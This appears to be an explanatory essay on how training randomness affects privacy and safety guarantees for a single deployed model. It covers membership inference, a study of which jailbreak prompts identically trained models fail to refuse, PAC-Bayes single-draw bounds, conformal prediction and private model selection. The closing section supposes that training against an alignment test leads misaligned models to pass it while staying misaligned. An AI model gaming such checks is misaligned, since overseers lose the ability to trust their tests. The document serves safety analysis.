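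Pollock, Shilov and colleagues point out in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* that the best attacks require training hundreds of extra models, which takes too much compute for many practical uses. They propose a way to find the records most at risk with less compute.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model was trained on a random half of a fixed pool of web text, so both the dataset and the draw changed from model to model. When the models were trained on their data for a single pass, as is common in large training runs, the attack scored between 0.55 and 0.70. The score did not rise steadily with size. It was 0.69 for a model with 302 million parameters and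 0.55 for one with 489 million. One possible reason they give is that subtle differences between training runs can change the attack's result for a few records, which matters when the attack identifies few records.

They also found that examples a model sees late in training tend to be more exposed, although the length of an example complicates the pattern. Because the order of the data is random, two people with similar records can face different risks from the released model, and a different order could reverse which of them faces the greater risk.

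In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) reviewed representative membership inference attacks and concluded that they are weak privacy threats under realistic conditions, so using them to measure privacy risk can exaggerate it. If they are right, the high-risk records in *Lost in the Averages* are less alarming, but the usual method of measurement would still identify the wrong people as the most exposed.

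### Which requests a model refuses

The same distinction between settings, datasets and draws applies to safety. Developers pretrain a language model to predict text from a huge collection, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around those refusals. Developers test for jailbreaks on one model and usually treat the results as facts about its training data and safety training.

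Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether a second training run would give the same results. They started from 75 existing 1-billion-parameter models, three for each of 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text). The three models for each recipe differed only in their pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues then post-trained each model twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models.

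They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 adversarial test prompts, and used another model to judge which responses were refusals. A model's profile was the rate at which it failed to refuse each prompt, and they correlated the profiles of pairs of models. With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would not match perfectly, so they applied a standard correction for sampling noise.

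The table shows how similar two models were, depending on what differed between them. Each row adds a difference to those in the row above. The third column covers the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, and gives their success rate on the other model as a fraction of their rate on the first. The last column covers the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least 9 times in 10, and gives the share that the other model also failed to refuse at least that often.

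| What differs | Correlation | Success of the strongest prompts on the other model | Reliable failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Data recipe | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

Two models that share a pretraining run fail on almost the same prompts. Most of the drop in similarity comes from repeating pretraining on the same data, and also changing the data reduces similarity only a little more. This order held in all 25 recipes.

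The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took a model and searched candidates from all 75 runs for one with the same pretraining run but a different post-training seed. They found the right run every time, and with a random set of just 50 prompts they found it in 98 percent of attempts. They identified the right data recipe for a model from a new run in only 24 of 50 cases.

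The third column of the table is more reassuring than the correlations. The prompts that work best against one model work about 93 percent as well against another model trained with the same recipe, so a tester who finds a serious weakness in one model has probably found one in the others. The most effective template is less consistent. Many of the prompts came from 91 templates, and the most effective one was the same in only 27 percent of pairs of models from separate pretraining runs of the same recipe, compared with 67 percent of pairs that shared a pretraining run.

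### How often, as opposed to where

A correlation compares the pattern of failures and ignores the overall level. One model could fail twice as often as another on every prompt, and their profiles would still correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore looked separately at each model's average failure rate and split its variance into three parts:

- The data recipe accounts for 49 percent, with an uncertainty interval from 12 to 70 percent.
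- The pretraining run within a recipe accounts for 32 percent (16 to 59).
- The post-training seed accounts for 19 percent (11 to 37).

The recipe seems to matter much more for how often a model fails than for where it fails, but these intervals overlap so much that even the order of the three sources is uncertain. If the estimates are taken at face value, the two random sources together explain about half of the variation in the overall failure rate.

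Models trained with the same recipe differ enough to mislead anyone who compares recipes by training one model with each. A single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, and the recipes themselves differed by about as much (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong in 23 percent of cases, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduced the typical error from 3.4 to 2.0 points.

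The post-training seed has a larger effect here than the correlation of 0.984 suggests. Two models from the same pretraining run have nearly the same weak spots, but one can still be somewhat weaker overall.

### The same seed twice

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The initial weights were bit-for-bit identical and the data came in the same order, but the new runs used different hardware and software. Every run then went through the usual post-training.

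Runs with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. If the seed determined the model, the repeats should have matched the original about as well as two siblings match, which is a correlation of 0.985 for this recipe. The two repeats had a correlation of 0.851 with each other, even though they shared hardware and software and differed only in the unpredictable rounding on graphics processors.

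Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no measurable difference. The correlation was 0.822 in either case, compared with 0.823 for runs that shared neither.

For models of this kind, a developer cannot reproduce the deployed model's weak spots by recording its seed and training again, so he has to keep the weights. Experiments that vary only the seeds can also miss part of the randomness in training.

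### Do larger models agree more?

*Identically Trained Language Models* is a preprint that covers only small models from one family. Chang and colleagues skipped the reinforcement learning stages at the end of the post-training recipe they followed because those stages add no safety data. Their automatic judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53 percent. A check of its labels lowered this estimate to 28 percent.

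To check whether the judge had caused the result, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model had produced each one. By these labels, models that shared a pretraining run still agreed more than models that did not. The difference in correlation was 0.156 (interval 0.04 to 0.29), compared with 0.203 by the judge's labels on the same responses. The result also held with different safety data.

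Size is harder to rule out, because other work suggests that larger models may become more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds per size. At many points during training, it measured how much two models' next-token predictions differed.

The models went through four phases. At first they all gave every token about the same probability. They then became more similar as they learned which words are common, and quickly grew apart when each began to use context in its own way. From about step 2,000 they slowly became more similar again. The larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. All of them got better at predicting text throughout, so two models can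 both improve while becoming less similar.

If the trend continues, two frontier models trained on the same data might end up much closer than two models with a billion parameters. That might not settle the question of risk, because Fehlauer and colleagues found that the agreement was concentrated in frequent tokens. On rare tokens, the models ended up further apart than at the start of training. A person's phone number is rare text, and an adversarial prompt is also unlike most of the training data.

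Models that make similar predictions can also carry different risks. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained with a larger ε made more similar predictions on held-out text than models trained with a smaller ε, but differed more in how much they memorized.

Chang and colleagues measured the correlation between pretraining runs of the same recipe at three model sizes. It was 0.784 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.770 with 300 million and 0.814 with 1 billion. This is weak evidence that agreement may be higher among the largest models, because each figure comes from only three pretraining runs of one recipe.

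Extending this research to frontier models would require training several of them. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU hours each, and frontier models are far larger. They also write that, to their knowledge, no earlier study had tested whether a model from a second pretraining run with the same safety training would fail on the same prompts, even for small models. Frontier models receive much heavier safety training, and it is unknown whether this would erase the differences between pretraining runs.

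A developer with one pretraining run can still repeat the post-training, which is much cheaper. If frontier models behave like the small ones, the repeated runs would show some of the variation in how often the model fails, but almost none of the variation in where it fails, because they would all inherit the weak spots of the same pretraining run.

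## Can a bound on the average model become a bound on the one drawn?

A developer who cannot train many models may still have a theorem that bounds the average risk of the models training could produce. Markov's inequality is the simplest way to apply that bound to the one deployed model, and it requires only that risk is never negative. If the average risk is at most m, the probability that the drawn model has a risk of t or more is at most m/t.

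Suppose the average risk is at most 1 percent. If more than 5 percent of runs produced a model with risk of 20 percent or more, those runs alone would push the average above 1 percent. The drawn model's risk is therefore below 20 percent with probability at least 95 percent.

If the developer accepts a failure probability of β, Markov's inequality limits the drawn model's risk to 1/β times the bound on the average. That factor is 20 for 95 percent confidence and 100 for 99 percent. If the bound on the average is 1 percent, the limit at 99 percent confidence is 100 percent, which every model satisfies.

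No bound based only on the average can improve on Markov's limit. For example, a procedure might produce a model with a risk of 20 percent in 5 percent of runs and a perfect model in the rest, for an average risk of 1 percent. *The wrong direction of Jensen's inequality is algorithmically right* (2022) notes that only a two-point distribution of this kind reaches the limit. The lottery procedure, whose models fail either always or never, is an extreme case.

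Knowing how much the risk varies between runs gives a much tighter bound. If the standard deviation were half a percentage point, a related inequality (Cantelli's) would guarantee that the drawn model's risk is below about 3.2 percent with at least 95 percent probability. But a developer with one model cannot measure that standard deviation.

Even a well-regarded algorithm can do no better than Markov's inequality. The one-inclusion graph algorithm learns yes-or-no rules from examples, and its average risk is as low as theory allows. Manfred Warmuth, one of its inventors, conjectured that it would also have the best possible high-probability bound. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) refuted this in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*. For every practically interesting family of rules, they constructed a version of the algorithm that is optimal on average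 but has no better high-probability bound than Markov's inequality gives. The randomness here is in the training data, so an unlucky dataset corresponds to an unlucky seed.

### Two distributions over models

PAC-Bayes theory gives a bound on average risk that developers can calculate from their training data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct.") It uses two probability distributions over models:

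- **The reference distribution**, which the developer fixes before seeing the data. It could be Gaussian noise around a network's random initial weights.
- **The learned distribution**, which comes out of training. It could be Gaussian noise of the same size around the trained weights.

Theorists call the reference distribution the prior and the learned distribution the posterior. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) point out in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* that the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule, and that the prior may be only a device for the analysis.

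Let p(θ) be the density of the reference distribution at a model θ, and q(θ) the density of the learned distribution. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of ln(q(θ)/p(θ)) over models drawn from the learned distribution. It is zero if training leaves the learned distribution equal to the reference, and it grows as the data move the two apart.

The classical bound, in the form that Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) give, covers any risk between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − β over the choice of n training examples,

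average true risk ≤ average training error + √( (KL + ln(2√n/β)) / (2n) ).

A model chosen before seeing the data cannot have been fitted to chance patterns in the data, so its training error is an unbiased estimate of its risk. Training can fit a model to those patterns, and the KL divergence limits how much.

The KL between two Gaussians with the same spread σ is d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between their centers. If training moved the weights by 31.6σ, KL is about 500. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.05, the square-root term is √(508.3/20,000), or 0.159. If the average training error is 2 percent, the average true risk is at most about 18 percent. A larger σ would reduce KL, but it would also add more noise to the trained weights and raise the training error.

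The average error is the right number for someone who draws a new model for every prediction, as PAC-Bayes theory usually assumes, but few users do this. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer and random changes would erode trust. Markov's inequality can turn the 18 percent bound on the average into a bound that holds for at least 95 percent of draws. But that bound is 18 percent divided by 0.05, or 360 percent, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent.

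### The bound for a single draw

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) credits Olivier Catoni with the first PAC-Bayes bounds for one drawn model, and notes that almost every averaged bound has such a counterpart. The literature often calls them "disintegrated" bounds. They replace KL, which is an average over models, with the log ratio at the model that was drawn. With probability at least 1 − β over both the training data and the draw of θ,

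true risk of θ ≤ training error of θ + √( (ln(q(θ)/p(θ)) + ln(2√n/β)) / (2n) ).

The log ratio has the same form as a privacy loss, with the learned distribution in place of M(D) and the reference distribution in place of M(D′). KL is the mean of the log ratio, just as 0.125 was the mean privacy loss for the clinic's noisy count. The log ratio is much larger here because the reference distribution uses none of the 10,000 records, whereas D and D′ differ in only one.

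As with the Gaussian privacy loss, the variance of the log ratio is also twice its mean. A mean of 500 therefore gives a variance of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 31.6. The table shows how the draw affects the square-root term.

| Draw | Log ratio | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations lucky | 437 | 0.149 |
| At the mean | 500 | 0.159 |
| Two standard deviations unlucky | 563 | 0.169 |

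Moving from the average model to the drawn one therefore adds about one percentage point to the bound in an unlucky case, whereas Markov's inequality multiplied it by 20.

The single-draw bound is so much cheaper because its proof applies Markov's inequality to a different quantity. The general theorem comes from Rivasplata and colleagues. The version for training error and risk needs a measure of the gap between two error rates a and b:

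kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

For any model that does not depend on the data, the average of exp(n · kl(training error‖true risk)) over datasets is at most 2√n. The same bound holds on average over models drawn from the reference distribution, because the developer chose that distribution before seeing the data.

But the developer draws from the learned distribution. To correct for this, the proof multiplies the exponential by p(θ)/q(θ), so that a model that training made 100 times as probable counts for a hundredth as much. The average of the product is again at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, the product is at most 2√n/β with probability at least 1 − β, and taking logarithms gives

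n · kl(training error of θ‖true risk of θ) ≤ ln(q(θ)/p(θ)) + ln(2√n/β).

This is the exact theorem, and the square-root version follows because 2(a − b)² ≤ kl(a‖b). Now 1/β appears inside a logarithm, so lowering β from 0.05 to one in a million raises the square-root term only from 0.159 to 0.161.

The exact theorem is also tighter than the square-root version when the training error is low. If the drawn model has a training error of 2 percent, the exact theorem gives a risk of at most 10.0 percent for a draw at the mean and 10.7 percent for the unlucky draw. The square-root version gives 17.9 and 18.9 percent.

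### Conditions and alternatives

A developer has to know q(θ) to use the single-draw bound. She knows it if she added Gaussian noise to the trained weights herself. An ordinary training run, with random initial weights and shuffled batches, has no formula for q(θ), for the same reason that nobody can calculate the privacy loss at a network's final weights. The bound therefore does not cover models from ordinary training runs.

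She also has to choose her training method in advance. The averaged bound holds for all learned distributions at once, but the single-draw bound holds only for the distribution that the chosen method produces.

The log ratio is awkward to minimize during training because it changes with every draw. Viallard and colleagues therefore proved a single-draw bound that uses a Rényi divergence between the two distributions, which is the same for every draw. The bound depends on λ > 1, which the developer chooses in advance. In the example with KL = 500, the square-root term is 0.196 for λ = 1.5 and 0.173 for λ = 1.09. Both are larger than the 0.169 of the unlucky draw, but the developer knows the term's value before drawing.

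A better reference distribution can improve all these bounds more than a lucky draw can. One option is to train it on part of the data. Suppose training the reference on half of the 10,000 examples cuts KL from 500 to 50. The square-root term, computed with the other 5,000 examples, is then 0.076, less than half the original figure.

With differential privacy, a developer can use all the training data both to choose the reference distribution and to compute the bound. Rivasplata and colleagues describe a result by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy for the averaged bound, which allows the reference distribution to depend on the training data if drawing a model from it satisfies pure ε-differential privacy. The developer then adds nε²/2 + ε√((n/2) ln(4/β)) + ln 2 to KL. With 10,000 examples, this addition is about 2.7 for ε = 0.01, about 66 for ε = 0.1 and more than 5,000 for ε = 1.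 The method therefore needs a much smaller ε than most private models have.

A developer with plenty of data can avoid all of this. If she holds back 2,000 examples and tests the finished model on them, its true risk is at most its test error plus 0.027 with 95 percent probability. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality and requires no reference distribution or known noise. PAC-Bayes bounds are more attractive when data is scarce, because they can use every example for both training and the certificate.

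### Certificates for one majority vote

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on majority votes, in which many simple classifiers vote on an answer and some votes count more than others.

Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, learned a distribution over sets of weights, drew one set, and used the single-draw theorem to certify the resulting vote. They compared this with an earlier method that certifies the average risk over all the votes that could be drawn, training separate votes for each method. In their tests with two possible answers, each voter compared one feature to a threshold. The table gives percentages averaged over ten repetitions, with β = 0.05.

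| Dataset (number of examples) | Bound on the average vote | Bound on the drawn vote | Test error of the drawn vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after surgery (306) | 42.2 | 51.5 | 26.8 |
| Credit approval (690) | 28.6 | 33.0 | 17.0 |
| Phishing websites (2,456) | 13.6 | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Svmguide1 (7,089) | 9.3 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| Income above $50,000 (32,561) | 24.8 | 26.8 | 24.1 |

Bastian and colleagues conclude that certifying a single vote loosens the bound very little. That is fair for the larger datasets, but on the surgery data the bound rose by nine points to more than 50 percent, so it no longer guarantees better performance than a coin toss. The single-draw bound also varied much more between repetitions there, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the averaged bound. Part of this variation presumably comes from luck in the draw, although the training was also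 less stable.

For tasks with more than two answers, the data were split in half and one vote was drawn from each half. The certificate then bounds the average risk of the two votes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that bound was 16.0 percent, which would allow one vote to have a risk of 32 percent if the other were perfect.

Leblanc and Germain remove the draw and bound the risk of a weighted vote that the developer picks. They start with the average risk of a voter drawn with probability equal to its weight. The vote is wrong only when voters with at least half of the weight are wrong, so on those examples a random voter errs at least half the time. The risk of the vote is therefore at most twice the average risk of a voter, a bound that theorists have known for decades.

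Leblanc and Germain reduce the factor of two by checking how evenly the weights can split. Three voters with equal weight can't split in half, so the vote errs only when at least two of them are wrong. On those examples, a random voter is wrong at least two thirds of the time, so the factor falls to 1.5. If a random voter errs 10 percent of the time, the vote errs at most 15 percent.

On 12 datasets, the new bounds were at least as tight as those from older methods, and often about half as large. For predicting income, the new bound was 23.2 percent and the best alternative was 46.9 percent, though the test errors were about the same. No model is drawn at random, so the failure probability covers only the choice of training data.

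The tighter bound sometimes came with a worse model. On MNIST, the new method gave a bound of 23.6 percent for a vote with a test error of 22.6 percent. The best older bound was 26.9 percent, but its vote had a test error of only 8.0 percent. One likely reason is that the new method tightens the bound by setting small weights to zero and increasing large ones. This makes an even split impossible, but a vote dominated by a few voters loses much of the benefit of voting. Most users would prefer the vote with the 8 percent error, despite its looser bound.

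### Coverage in conformal prediction

The same gap between the average and the individual case appears in conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed for adding error bars to any model's predictions. The method produces a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in a hospital. The hospital runs the model on 100 past patients who were not in the training data and measures how far off each prediction was. It sorts the 100 errors and takes the 91st smallest, say 2.5 days. For each new patient, the hospital reports the prediction plus or minus 2.5 days.

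If the new patient comes from the same population as the 100 calibration patients, her error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101 when added to theirs. It is therefore at or below the 91st smallest calibration error with probability 91/101, or 90.1 percent. This probability is an average over both the new patient and the 100 calibration patients.

But the hospital calibrates once and then uses the same 2.5 days for everyone. The share of future patients whose stay falls within the range is fixed from then on, and it depends on which 100 patients the hospital used. If the errors are independent and have no ties, this share follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90.1 percent and a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

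About 45 percent of calibration sets therefore give a range that covers fewer than 90 percent of future patients, and about 5.5 percent give one that covers fewer than 85 percent. Markov's inequality is useless here because dividing the average miss rate of 10 percent by 0.05 gives a bound of 200 percent. The hospital can get a much better bound from the exact distribution, which is known.

The hospital can use the distribution to get a guarantee about its own range. If it sets the range using the kth smallest of the 100 calibration errors, coverage falls below 90 percent when at least k of those errors lie below the 90th percentile of all errors. The probability of this is 5.8 percent for k = 95 and 2.4 percent for k = 96. So if the hospital uses the 96th smallest error, its range covers at least 90 percent of future patients with a probability of 97.6 percent.

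The stricter guarantee requires a wider range, which covers about 95 percent of patients on average. With more calibration data, the range needs less widening. With 1,000 patients, the standard deviation of the coverage falls to 0.9 points. The hospital can then use the 916th smallest error and be 95 percent confident that the range covers at least 90 percent of patients, with an average coverage of 91.5 percent.

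### The share β that the bound leaves out

A single-draw bound is about one model, but its probability still refers to the whole process that produced the model. With β = 0.05, the bound may fail for 1 in 20 combinations of dataset and draw, and in those cases the theorem puts no limit on the model's risk. The hospital's stricter setting likewise still fails for 2.4 percent of calibration sets.

The developer can tell partly how lucky she was by calculating the log ratio, and the bound gets looser when the ratio is high. But she cannot tell whether her model's training error is misleadingly low, because cases where the bound fails can look exactly the same to her as cases where it holds.

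Drawing another model may not help, because the 5 percent failure probability could come entirely from 1 dataset in 20 for which every draw violates the bound. If the developer instead chooses β = 0.0025, which is 0.05 squared, Markov's inequality implies that for at least 95 percent of datasets, the bound holds for at least 95 percent of draws. In the example with KL = 500, this raises the square-root term only from 0.159 to 0.160.

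Because a small β loosens the bound only slightly, she can make an unlucky draw very improbable. If she sets β to one in a million and the model then does much worse on new data than the bound allows, a mistake in the code is a more likely explanation than bad luck, as it was for the model that reproduced one woman's record. Another possible explanation is that the new data come from a different population than the training examples.

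## What changes when several models are trained and one is chosen?

Developers usually train several models with different seeds or settings, score them and deploy the best. A guarantee about one run does not cover the chosen model, because that model is no longer a random draw from the training procedure.

Suppose 1 percent of runs produce a model with a hidden defect, and a developer trains 20 models and ships the one with the highest score. If the defect is unrelated to the score, the shipped model is defective with probability 1 percent, the same as after a single run. If defective models always score lower than sound ones, she ships a defective model only when all 20 have the defect, which practically never happens. If defective models always score higher, she ships one whenever at least one of the 20 has the defect, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

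A weaker link between the defect and the score also matters. If scores follow a bell curve across runs and the defect adds one standard deviation to the score, the chance of deploying a defective model is about 4.5 percent. Such a link appeared among the language models with equal ε, where the settings that improved accuracy also tended to increase memorization.

A developer who doesn't know how the defect affects the score has to allow for the best of k runs failing up to k times as often as a single run. This only slightly loosens the PAC-Bayes bounds for a single draw, because the failure probability β appears inside a logarithm. Choosing among k models can weaken a privacy guarantee much more, because it can multiply ε itself.

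### How the choice reveals data

If the developer scores the models on private data, anyone who learns which one she chose also learns something about that data. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, give a small constructed example. They trained a classifier to separate 40 points into two groups, with one setting, the penalty for mistakes. On the original data, a heavier penalty lowered accuracy. After they added eight outliers to one group, accuracy was highest at a penalty of about 8. An observer who sees the chosen penalty can therefore guess whether the outliers were in the data.

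The leak remains if the developer tunes without privacy protection and then trains the final model with DP-SGD. The final run protects the data it uses, but the developer has already chosen the settings using the same data. Papernot and Steinke add that a setting can carry little information because it is usually a single number, so only unusual records change it noticeably.

The obvious remedy is to make every tuning run private as well. If each of the k runs is ε-differentially private, the total privacy loss can reach kε, even when only the best model is published.

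Suppose a training run either succeeds or fails. It succeeds 27 percent of the time with one woman's record in the data and 73 percent of the time without it, which is the largest difference that ε = 1 allows. The developer trains ten models and publishes the best, so the published model is a failed one only if all ten runs fail. This happens with probability 4.4 percent with the woman's record and about 2 in a million without it. The ratio of these probabilities is e¹⁰, so the privacy loss at this output is 10.

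### Stopping at random

In this example, the observer knows that ten runs failed. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, found that the developer can hide this by making the number of runs random. After each run, she stops with probability γ and publishes the best model so far, and otherwise she trains another.

With γ = 10 percent, she trains ten models on average. The probability that she publishes a failed model is now 21 percent with the woman's record and 3.5 percent without it, so the privacy loss is about 1.8 instead of 10. A failed model may come from a single unlucky run, so it is much weaker evidence about the woman's record.

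The general bound is 3ε, and its proof is short. Let p be the probability that a single run produces a particular model, p₀ the probability that a run produces a better one, and p₁ = p₀ + p. The whole search publishes that model with probability

γp / [(γ + (1 − γ)p₀) × (γ + (1 − γ)p₁)].

Changing one person's record changes each of p, p₀ and p₁ by a factor of at most e^ε. It therefore changes the whole expression by a factor of at most e^(3ε), however many runs the developer makes on average.

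Liu and Talwar assume that the observer sees only the published model. If the developer also announces that this search took ten runs, the loss at a failed model is 10 again. As with the published coin in the survey, an observer learns nothing about the data from the number of runs alone, but the protection depends on keeping that number secret.

Papernot and Steinke showed that the bound depends on how the number of runs is chosen. With the logarithmic distribution, in which the chance of k runs is proportional to (1 − γ)^k / k, the bound falls to 2ε. But this distribution often gives only one run, so the published model tends to be worse. The table assumes ε = 1 for a single run and ranks the published model among all the models that a single run could produce.

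| Number of runs | ε of the published model | Chance of only one run | Average rank of the published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1 | 100% | 50th percentile |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 0% | 91st percentile |
| Coin flip after each run, 10 on average | 3 | 10% | 83rd percentile |
| Logarithmic, 10 on average | 2 | 27% | 75th percentile |

### Why the cost is about 2ε

A developer who knows in advance what score is good enough can repeat the training until a model reaches it. Liu and Talwar prove that if each run is ε-differentially private, the whole search is 2ε-differentially private. The probability that the search publishes a particular passing model is the probability that a single run produces it, divided by the probability that a single run passes. One person's record can raise the first probability and lower the second, each by a factor of up to e^ε, so the published model's probability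 can grow by a factor of up to e^(2ε).

Suppose only two kinds of model pass. With the woman's record, 0.27 percent of runs produce model A and 3.7 percent produce model B. Without it, 0.1 percent produce A and 10 percent produce B. Each probability changes by a factor of 2.7, as ε = 1 allows. But among the models that pass, the share of A is 6.9 percent with her record and 1 percent without it, a factor of 6.9, close to the limit of e² ≈ 7.4.

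Liu and Talwar show that the factor of two is unavoidable, even in simple settings. Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2026), in *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing*, still describe a privacy loss just above 2ε as the best achievable under a reasonable notion of accuracy.

### Private selection with DP-SGD

These bounds assume pure differential privacy, which DP-SGD does not provide. Liu and Talwar extended the 3ε result to a positive δ, but their bound on δ is weak. If each run has δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and the search does ten runs on average, their theorem gives a δ of about 0.3 percent for the published model, which is far too high for most datasets. They did not try to optimize the δ term.

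Papernot and Steinke avoided most of this loss by using Rényi differential privacy, where the privacy loss from selection grows with the logarithm of the average number of runs. For a procedure with ρ = 0.1 in concentrated differential privacy (ε ≈ 2.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶), their formula gives ε ≈ 3.7 for the best of a random number of runs, drawn from the logarithmic distribution with an average of ten. Adding up the privacy loss of ten separate runs would give ε ≈ 8.4.

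They also tested the method by tuning the learning rate of a small network on MNIST, repeating the whole search 500 times. Drawing the number of runs from a Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given level of privacy. The number drawn can be zero, in which case the developer has to publish something that does not depend on the data.

Tuning also takes a lot of computing time, since each setting needs its own training run. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, reduced both the computing time and the privacy loss by tuning on a random subset of the data and extrapolating the best settings to the full dataset. In their experiments, this consistently gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's method.

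The developer may also want to choose ε by looking at the results. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues proved in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) that she can. Suppose she trains models at ε = 1 and ε = 4, and the search publishes one trained at ε = 1. The ex-post privacy loss is then at most about 2, even though the search also trained and rejected models at ε = 4. The ex ante guarantee is about 8, because it has to cover the case where a model trained at ε = 4 is chosen.

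Ghazi and colleagues, who call this result counterintuitive, explain it with a simpler search that adds noise to each candidate's score and compares it with one random threshold. The rejected candidates affect the output only because their scores fell below the threshold. One person's record can change each score by at most 1, so raising the threshold by 1 offsets its effect on all the rejected candidates at once. The search's total ε is a small fixed amount for that shift plus twice the winner's ε. Ligett and colleagues' method for the same purpose was limited to simple kinds of noise, but this one also works with DP-SGD.

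### The ε that papers report

Papernot and Steinke wrote in 2021 that practitioners often ignored the privacy loss from tuning. A 2025 review, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, says that researchers should "ideally" count it.

Some researchers count part of the privacy loss from tuning. For its private baselines, *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) set aside half of the privacy budget for choosing the learning rate. The final run still received about 87 percent of the budget, because it was measured on a scale where the squares of the privacy losses add up. The researchers fixed the other settings after looking at the combined results of earlier tuning. Choosing settings this way adds no privacy loss if the earlier tuning used unrelated data, but it does if the tuning used the same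 records.

Papernot and Steinke found that accounting for tuning may double or triple ε, and suggested that developers who find this prohibitive could publish two values, one for the final run and one for the whole process. A reader who sees only one value needs to know which it is. If it covers a single run, and the developer chose that run by comparing models on the same data, the guarantee does not apply to the published model.

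### Algorithms that may return nothing

Liu and Talwar's search for a model that reaches a known score can also end without returning a model. Some algorithms for safe machine learning are designed to allow this, including the Seldonian algorithms that Philip Thomas and co-authors introduced in 2019. The user defines what counts as unsafe and chooses a probability β, and the algorithm guarantees that it returns an unsafe model with probability at most β. A typical design trains a candidate on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the test does not show with enough confidence that the candidate is safe, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

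The probability β covers all runs, including runs that return no model, which count as safe. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run such an algorithm on their own data with β = 5 percent, and 100 of them get a model. The guarantee allows 50 unsafe models on average, which could be half of the models in use. In general, if the algorithm returns a model with probability r, the guarantee limits the unsafe share of returned models to β/r.

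How close the share comes to this limit depends on how often training produces an unsafe candidate. The table assumes β = 5 percent, a test that wrongly passes 5 percent of unsafe candidates, and an 80 percent chance that a safe candidate passes.

| Unsafe candidates | Runs that return a model | Runs that return an unsafe model | Unsafe share of returned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
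| 50% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 36% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The algorithm's guarantee holds in every row. In the last row, training cannot find a safe solution, so every model the algorithm returns is one that the test wrongly passed.

β is the right number for a hospital that is deciding whether to use the algorithm and can manage without a model. A hospital that has already received a model needs to know what share of returned models are unsafe, which requires r. One run gives little evidence about r, but a hospital that has seen the algorithm succeed on most similar problems has good reason to think r is high. If r is 90 percent, at most 5.6 percent of returned models are unsafe.

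The user could ask for a smaller β, but a stricter test also rejects more safe candidates, which lowers r. Trying again does not help either. A hospital that collects new data after each refusal and repeats the process will eventually get a model, but with β = 5 percent and r = 10 percent, that model is unsafe with probability up to 50 percent.

### Rejecting a model and training again

Alignment researchers have also discussed training several models and choosing one. An aligned model pursues the goals its developers intended. Suppose that only 10 percent of training runs produce an aligned model, and that the developers have a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail.

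Out of 1,000 runs, 100 produce aligned models, of which 90 pass. The other 900 produce misaligned models, of which 90 also pass. If the developers keep training new models until one passes, that model is aligned with probability 90/180, or 50 percent. This takes between five and six runs on average. Liu and Talwar's theorem includes the general result that a search repeated until something passes returns each passing output with probability proportional to how often a single run produces it.

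The developers could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training then favors any change in the weights that makes the model pass. If a small change can make a misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned, training will probably find that change, because making the model aligned would take a much larger one. Almost every model would then pass, but the share of aligned models could stay near 10 percent. Nobody can prove that this would happen, because it depends on the path that training takes.

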